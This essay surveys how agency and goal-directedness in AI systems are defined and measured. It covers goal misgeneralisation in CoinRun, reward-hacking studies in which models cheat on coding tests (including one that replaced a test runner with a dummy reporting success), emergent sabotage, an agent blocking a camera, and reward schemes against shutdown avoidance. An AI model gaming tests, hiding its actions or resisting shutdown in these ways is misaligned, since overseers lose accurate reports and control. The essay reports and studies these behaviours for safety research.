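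Turner's essay covers only policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, but this example is still within its scope because the network can learn its strategy from such a method. He also says he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining text includes a lot about reward, so thoughts about how to get a high score can occur in such a model's early attempts, and training can strengthen them along with everything else. If his argument is right, we still can't call a system a reward-seeker just because someone trained it with reward, and we need experiments to find out whether a particular system has become one.

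### One reward, two goals

The best-known experiments on this are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the end earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the coin was somewhere else in the test levels, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

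The agent was still skilled but pursued the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. An agent that runs to the end will often hit a coin that happens to lie in its way, so getting the coin doesn't show that the agent was seeking it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun with 100,000 levels and 200 million training steps, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and the trained agent 59.1%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

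Langosco and colleagues tested the guess that the agent had learned to "go to the end" by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and these values did not differ significantly with whether a coin was visible. One training run with one reward had thus produced a policy that moved right and value estimates that peaked near the wall, and neither tracked the coin. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic's values would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall or turn back to it.

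Other tests produced different substitutes. An agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze went for a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had become something like an end in itself, whereas a policy optimal for the training reward would have left the spare keys alone.

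How far the goal misgeneralised depended on the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Both experiments kept the reward function the same and changed how often going right failed to earn the reward.

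Langosco and colleagues obtained the most telling result about agenticity scores by applying the agents-and-devices calculation of Orseau, McGregor and Legg to policies on a small grid. A policy that found the goal wherever it was had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and so did a policy that went to the wrong place after the goal moved. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. So someone could correctly predict that training would produce an agent and still be wrong about the agent's goal. However, the calculation considered only goals of reaching one particular square, and Langosco and colleagues say that it soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

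### When reward hacking spreads

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal. In reward hacking, the system learns to exploit a flaw in the reward. For example, a coding model might make a program exit with a success code before the tests run. Someone who read the reward function closely would predict this hacking, because the function as written rewards passing tests. It is harder to predict whether a model that learns to cheat on tests will also behave badly elsewhere.

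*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a study that Anthropic reported in 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about some reward hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents about them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Models that learned to hack went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

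Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment in 2026 with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. Their coding tasks allowed three hacks. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them anyway. The misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the prompted runs where it was most frequent, the average rate over six tests was between 4% and 6.4%.

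When the knowledge came from documents instead, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. The highest average misbehaviour rate was 12.8%, in a run of the smaller Olmo model. Most of that came from a single test about framing a colleague, where it misbehaved 65% of the time. A control run with the hacks disabled also drifted towards misbehaviour, so it is less clear how much the hacking added. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than the control, but training on the documents had raised its misbehaviour rate before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic hadn't seen in its own model.

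The results also depended on a penalty that developers often add to training for drifting away from the starting model. Models trained with this penalty on the same tasks, with the same scoring flaws, still learned to hack. But their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, and they misbehaved less in other tests than models trained without it.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 without the documents or the hints. They used a more varied set of coding environments and let the models discover the hacks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it did, and in one case it learned to replace the test runner with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also hacked more often in unfamiliar environments, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests of misbehaviour stayed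 close to zero, although Kimi sometimes failed one test, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried telling a model during training that hacking was terrible, hoping it would come to see itself as disobedient, but this made no difference to the scores.

The unfamiliar environments are the best evidence here on whether training had produced a general drive for reward. In one of them, a maze, the models could have searched the files, found the reward function and exploited it. They rarely looked, though they succeeded when they did. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks, with at most a mild inclination to use them. They warn that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more consistent.

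How far reward hacking generalizes from one exploit to another also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models hacked significantly more on the new exploits only when explicitly asked to hack, whereas GPT-OSS models did so with or without being asked. A score for the reward function can't explain this difference, because it would be the same for both model families.

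### Making a system less agentic through its reward

If long-range goals come from rewards that arrive long after the actions that earn them, developers could try to prevent those goals by changing the rewards. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). It trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future, so later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions.

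In the corridor, MONA amounts to a discount of 0 plus approval. With that discount, the arrival reward alone would teach the machine nothing in states 0 and 1. If the overseer approves of pressing right there, the machine learns to press right everywhere, which is the same policy as before. The overseer now supplies the foresight, much as whoever chose the potentials did in the shaped reward.

The difference shows up when there is a plan the overseer wouldn't endorse. Suppose pressing left four times in state 0 breaks the sensor, which then reports an arrival at every step. Ordinary training would strengthen all four presses if the machine ever stumbled on them. Under MONA, the first three presses earn neither reward nor approval, so training doesn't favour them.

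Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, a model reviewing loans could secretly pass forbidden information to its own later steps, and in the third, an agent in a grid could block a camera to hide what it was doing. MONA prevented these multi-step hacks. It does not prevent hacks that take only one step, and the overseer's foresight limits how well a system trained with it can perform, unless good plans are easier to recognise than to invent.

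DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories"), a reward scheme from Elliott Thornley and colleagues, targets one instrumental goal, staying in operation. The agent plays a series of short episodes and can delay its own shutdown in each. Its reward for doing the task shrinks each time it repeats an episode length from earlier in the series.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose there are two lengths, the agent does the task perfectly either way for a reward of 1, and each repetition of a length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over ten episodes:

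| How the agent chooses the length | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| always the long episode | 6.5 |
| a fair coin in each episode | 8.0 |
| strict alternation | 8.2 |

An agent that can't remember earlier episodes can't alternate, so the best it can do is toss a fair coin. No reward of the form R(s, a, s′) could make a coin toss the only optimal choice. DReST can, because its reward depends on earlier episodes. A score defined only for R(s, a, s′) would therefore not apply to DReST.

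Thornley and colleagues tested the scheme in small grids where agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward settled on one episode length. The DReST agents chose between the lengths nearly at random and still collected coins effectively within each. A single number for agenticity would hide that they had lost the tendency to prefer longer episodes without becoming worse at the task. Success in small grids is weak evidence about a large pretrained model, which may treat a real threat of shutdown differently from a button on a grid.

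### The same best outcome with different training

Hu and colleagues changed a reward for the opposite purpose, to help language models complete long tasks such as repairing a damaged sales database. If a model gets a reward only for completing such a task, and it succeeds 5% of the time, then all eight attempts in a group fail in 66% of cases and the model learns nothing from that group.

They therefore built each task backwards from a complete, correct solution that the model never sees. A grader can compare the model's files with that solution after every turn and compute its progress Φ, from 0 for the untouched files to 1 for a finished job. The total reward for an attempt is

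R = 1 (if the attempt passes) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

This resembles potential shaping, except that Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential, which potential shaping would set to zero. Every attempt that passes earns 1.25 and no failed attempt earns more than 0.25, so the best runs are the same as before. Failed attempts, which used to tie, now rank by how far they got.

The change can reverse the ranking of policies that sometimes fail. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and is 90% finished when it fails, while another passes 20% of the time and achieves nothing when it fails. The second policy scores higher under the pass-or-fail reward, by 0.2 to 0.1, but the first scores higher under the new reward, by about 0.33 to 0.25. Hu and colleagues show that the ranking can reverse only if the pass rates differ by less than 0.2.

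To compare several rewards, they trained Qwen3.5-9B with each one on the same collection of tasks, then tested it on 18 others with five attempts at each.

| Reward in training | Average score | Tasks fully solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| pass or fail only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| pass or fail, plus each change in progress | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |
| pass or fail, plus the level of progress at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |

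The model trained on the pass-or-fail reward scored no better than before training. It improved when the reward also counted progress, even though both rewards rank the same runs highest. The improvement is small, and a difference of one solved task could be luck. The model in the last row differs in behaviour as well as score. It was rewarded repeatedly for being in a nearly finished state, so more of its attempts ran until they hit the length limit without submitting anything.

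Rewarding progress can do more harm when the system can stop partway. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. A system waits a long time in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. If the goal's reward is 100 and the wait is about 100 steps, going round the loop earns an average of 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, staying there forever earns 5 per step under the mistaken reward, while going round earns about 1. The optimal policy is therefore to stay, though the true reward for staying is −1 per step. Anyone who analysed the mistaken reward together with the transitions between states could predict this failure before training. Hu and colleagues avoid it by rewarding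 only the final level of progress and keeping that reward well below the reward for passing.

### What a score on the training reward can forecast

How much we can learn about a trained system from its reward function's score depends on what the training covered. The arrival reward has a higher foresight score than the button reward, but if both machines were successfully trained only on the original map, we can't use that difference to predict how they will behave on another map.

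Suppose instead that training alternates between the original corridor and the second map, with its walls and new link, and that the machine can tell which map it is on. Only the arrival reward requires different presses on the two maps, so the higher score now goes with a machine that adapts to the layout. This agrees with CoinRun, where the coin reward predicted the agent's goal much better once some training levels separated the coin from the end of the level. Still, there are only eight combinations of map and state, and the machine could have learned a table with an entry for each, so even this forecast covers only its behaviour, not its mechanism.

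A low agenticity score for the reward doesn't reliably predict a non-agentic system when training starts from a capable model. The button reward doesn't encourage planning, but it doesn't remove an existing ability to plan either. Once the machine presses correctly every time, all its attempts earn the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the updates stop. Any ability to plan that training hasn't already disturbed stays in the network.

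Predictions based on the training reward are safest when they concern rewarded behavior in situations like those in training. If a reward function rewards a hack that the model sometimes tries, more training will probably make the hack more common, as it did for both models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained. Someone has to test the trained model to find out whether it will sabotage a colleague's work or search for the reward file in an unfamiliar maze.

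## Which systems count as agents under each criterion

The table applies the three criteria to four systems: a chess program that searches for good moves, a language model trained only to predict text, the same model run in a loop with tools, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks. It lists what an evaluator would inspect and the resulting verdict, where "agent" means a high score and "not an agent" means a low one.

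| System | Reward function | Policy | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching chess program | Credit for winning, many moves later: agent | Games from many positions: agent | Code that searches through moves: agent |
| Text predictor | Credit for each next word: not an agent | Continuations of many texts: agent within one text, not across texts | Activations: unclear |
| Same model in a loop with tools | Same training objective: not an agent | Tasks with obstacles: agent if it recovers from them | Code of the loop, and activations: partly an agent |
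| Model trained on long tasks | Credit for finishing the task: agent | Familiar and unfamiliar tasks: depends on what it learned | Activations: unclear |

### The chess program and the text predictor

The chess program counts as an agent under every criterion. Its reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss may depend on a move made an hour earlier, it steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays, and its code searches for the best move. This classification applies only to how it plays chess. The states in its reward function are chess positions, so nothing in the function makes being switched off worse than staying on.

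The agreement would end if an engineer replaced the search with a network that outputs a strong move immediately, because an inspector would then have to look for a search inside the network.

The text predictor is the hardest case for the reward view. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it receives the start of a text that someone has already written and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its reward for a text of T tokens is

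R = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T and xₜ is the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token earns −0.69, and a probability of 0.9 earns −0.11. Because the text is fixed, a prediction changes its own reward and nothing that comes later. A one-step-greedy agent therefore does as well as any other, and by the length of foresight the objective scores as low as the button reward.

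Yet much of the text comes from people pursuing goals. To predict the record of a chess game between two masters, the model must favour moves that help whichever side is to move. It plays to win only as far as the players it imitates do, so if they are beginners, it should predict blunders that the searching program would avoid.

A score for the policy then depends on which texts the tester combines. Suppose half the texts in a test describe someone who goes right 95% of the time, and half describe someone who goes left 95% of the time. If the model imitates both perfectly, its MEG for the goal of going right is 0 per choice across all the texts, but 0.49 per choice within the first half. The maximum is 0.69.

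Defenders of the reward view can answer that the writers were the agents and the model only copies them, much as Block credits his machine's puns to its programmers. This answer is convincing when the model repeats a passage from its training data, but less so when it continues a negotiation that never took place, because no writer has worked out the next offer.

Looking inside a network might show whether it models the world or plans ahead. Arghal and colleagues cite research on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. Other studies they cite found that language models choose later words before producing the ones in between. So training on prediction can produce a world model, and language models seem to do at least some planning. Neither finding shows that a text predictor has a goal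 that lasts from one text to the next.

The low score for the training objective also depends on the data being fixed. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) point out that even simple predictive algorithms can follow incentives to shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. For example, a program might earn 1 each time it correctly guesses whether a user will click on news or sport, when the user picks each at random. On recorded clicks, every policy earns an average of 50 over 100 guesses. But if the guesses determine what the user sees, and ten guesses of sport in a row leave the user clicking on sport 90% of the time, then guessing sport every time earns an average of 5 + 81 = 86. A policy that changes the user now earns more, even though the rule for giving credit is the same.

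### The loop and the long tasks

A developer can run the text predictor in a loop by writing a program that gives the model a goal in words, carries out the commands in its output, adds the results to the text and prompts the model for the next command. This doesn't change the model's training, so the classification under the reward criterion stays the same, even if the system now books flights and deletes files.

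A defender could instead count the written goal as the reward function, although "book the cheapest flight" doesn't give a number for each step and nobody trained the model on it. Only testing can show how far that goal governs what the system does, for example by making the cheapest flight sell out halfway through the booking and seeing whether the system looks for the next cheapest. The mechanism is easier to inspect than that of the bare model because the loop is ordinary code that contains the goal, although any planning inside the network remains hard to see.

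Running a model many times doesn't by itself make an agent. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, compare dividing a job among several calls to a language model with dividing a program into subroutines, and argue that this implies no difference in goal-orientation. They are right about a system that makes ten calls to summarise ten pages and an eleventh to join the summaries. A loop that checks the result of each action and continues until it reaches the goal is different, because its next action depends on how far it is from the goal.

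Under the reward view, training on long tasks can turn a system that wasn't an agent into one, since most of the credit arrives at the end. But the system's behavior may not change. Hu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a pass-or-fail reward, and it averaged 0.25 on their tests both before and after training. It would still count as an agent under the reward view because of that training. When such training does work, a tester still has to find out which goal the system learned, as with the agents that ran past the coin.

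### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A system can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_able] − E[R_random])

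R_actual is the model's return, R_random is the return from choosing at random, and R_able is the return from the best policy within the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The models worked with three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, which they could measure and stack by typing commands. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the models knew that they could measure again. There were four tasks:

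- Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- Work out the division and build the towers, while some commands turn into random ones and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Do all of this without being given the heights.

Everitt and colleagues estimated ability by testing each part of a task separately. For the first task, they asked a model only for the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated what would happen if the model made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

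With blocks of 6, 8 and 10 cm, for instance, the best two-block tower is 18 cm and a random one averages 16 cm. If the simulated towers average 17.8 cm and the model's real ones average 17.2 cm, then GD = (17.2 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) ≈ 0.67. The model's real towers average 0.8 cm less than the best tower, 0.2 cm because of limited ability and 0.6 cm because the model didn't use all the ability it had.

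Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the two tasks that involved measuring were small enough to be due to chance.

The models often measured too little. All of them took fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, far too close to show which block was taller. The two GPT-4 models built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had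 to plan the towers.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but didn't close the gap. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so these results are less useful as a guide to current systems than as evidence that a model can have an ability without fully using it.

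The measure scores the policy, but it also needs an estimate of ability. As a result, the wire in the corridor oddly gets the full score of 1, because it always presses right and can do nothing else. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing a different goal.

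In other tests, models pursue a goal too much rather than too little. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tests computer-use agents and scores separately whether they intend to pursue a goal despite safety or feasibility problems and whether they complete the undesired action. The average intention score was 80.8%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.4% for intention but only 21.1% for completion, so its lower capability made it look safer than it was. A model could do badly on both kinds of test by putting too little effort into an ordinary task and continuing with one it should have refused.

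*Technical Report* (2025) tests an agent for goal drift, which is a failure to keep the same goal over time. The agent trades stocks under one goal while facing a competing one. The drift score counts both purchases that serve the competing goal and failures to sell stocks bought for a temporary purpose.

Arghal and colleagues separated ability from goals by using probes inside GPT-OSS-20B to reconstruct the model's apparent map of each grid. They then checked its moves against both that map and the real grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with a faulty idea of where things were.

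But about 87% of the model's moves matched the best moves on the real grid, compared with about 82.5% for the reconstructed map, so the map was not a better overall guide to its behaviour. The evidence that the model used the map is also weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model's own position was different. This changed its choice of moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once.

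### Skill at long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that skill at long tasks and want-like behaviour are more or less the same thing. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody planned for. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this behaviour "wanting" and makes no claim about what happens inside the system, so his criterion applies to the policy. Even a chess program shows a little "wanting" in this sense, because it keeps working towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

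Soares adds that the target a system pursues needn't be the one it was trained on. Like Turner, he gives the example of evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but left people wanting things like good meals and friends. A system trained on long tasks might likewise learn to pursue things that merely tended to accompany success. If it did, an attempt to switch it off would be another obstacle for it to get around.

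Several commenters replied that a tool could have the skill without wanting anything. A model might be excellent at answering the question "Which action would do most to achieve X?" Someone could ask it again after every setback and carry out each answer until the task was done. The next day they could ask about Y, and the model would answer just as well. The person or program asking the questions keeps returning to X, not the model. Another commenter accepted the argument for plans that have to survive surprises but doubted that it applied to design work. Even writing a book with foreshadowing, one of Soares's examples of a hard long task, may only require deciding what will happen, making notes and consulting them while writing.

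One reply was that language models do want things with suitable prompts, especially inside a loop, and that wanting is a spectrum. Part of the dispute is about whether the system in question is the model or the whole loop. The loop keeps returning to a goal X, so by Soares's definition it wants X, even if the model inside would serve any other goal equally well.

How the system responds when someone changes its instructions matters more. If it drops X and turns to Y, its operator can probably also get it to stop. Soares warns about a system that carries on with X. The block-stacking results can't show whether skill at long tasks leads to such systems, because they cover only goals given in the prompt. A test of goal drift is more relevant because it includes a competing goal.

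### Definitions in governance and industry

People who sell AI agents or write rules for them have their own definitions. Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to make an algorithmic system more agentic. The first two are achieving a goal without detailed instructions and affecting the world without a human in between. The third is goal-directedness, the degree to which a system "acts as if" it was designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective. The fourth is long-term planning, the degree to which it was designed or trained to make connected decisions towards a goal, or predictions about the distant future.

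Because of their wording, the goal-directedness and long-term planning criteria can give the same system different scores. A text predictor run in a loop might plan well because it learned to imitate people who plan. A tester could see this in its behavior and score it high on goal-directedness. But it would score low on long-term planning if nobody designed or trained it to plan, and the tester would need the developer's records to determine whether anyone had.

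*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect the world), goal complexity and generality.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

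The Go program AlphaGo resembles the chess program that all three criteria call an agent, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it below ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension except autonomy. They want to know how much oversight a system needs, and a program that can only play Go needs little, however consistently it plays to win. Scoring the training reward would also miss the effect of adding tools or memory, which they note can change the ratings even if the underlying model stays the same.

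Benthall and Clark trace how the meaning of "agentic AI" has shifted from the classic textbook sense, in which an agent senses its surroundings and acts to achieve goals. They argue that chatbots trained to win users' approval already meet this standard. OpenAI researchers define "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adapt and achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. The chip maker NVIDIA describes agentic AI as perceiving, reasoning, acting and learning. Benthall and Clark themselves define it as a software service that carries out several connected steps within a company's business processes, which excludes an autonomous deep-sea exploration robot.

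| Definition | What it refers to | What an outside evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | conduct, training and deployment | goal-directed conduct, but not what developers trained the system to do |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | conduct and deployment | range and difficulty of tasks, and perhaps how much supervision the system gets |
| OpenAI researchers | conduct | success on varied tasks with little help |
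| NVIDIA | conduct and construction | actions, but not how the system reasons or learns |
| Benthall and Clark | deployment | how a company uses the service |

None of these definitions requires a particular kind of reward function, although Chan and colleagues' fourth characteristic comes close because it concerns what developers trained the system to do. An evaluator with only outside access can apply the OpenAI definition most directly, by setting tasks and varying them, but the result describes the model, its hidden instructions and its loop together. The company can change any of these without telling the evaluator, after which the old score may no longer apply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing agents regularly, one deployment at a time.
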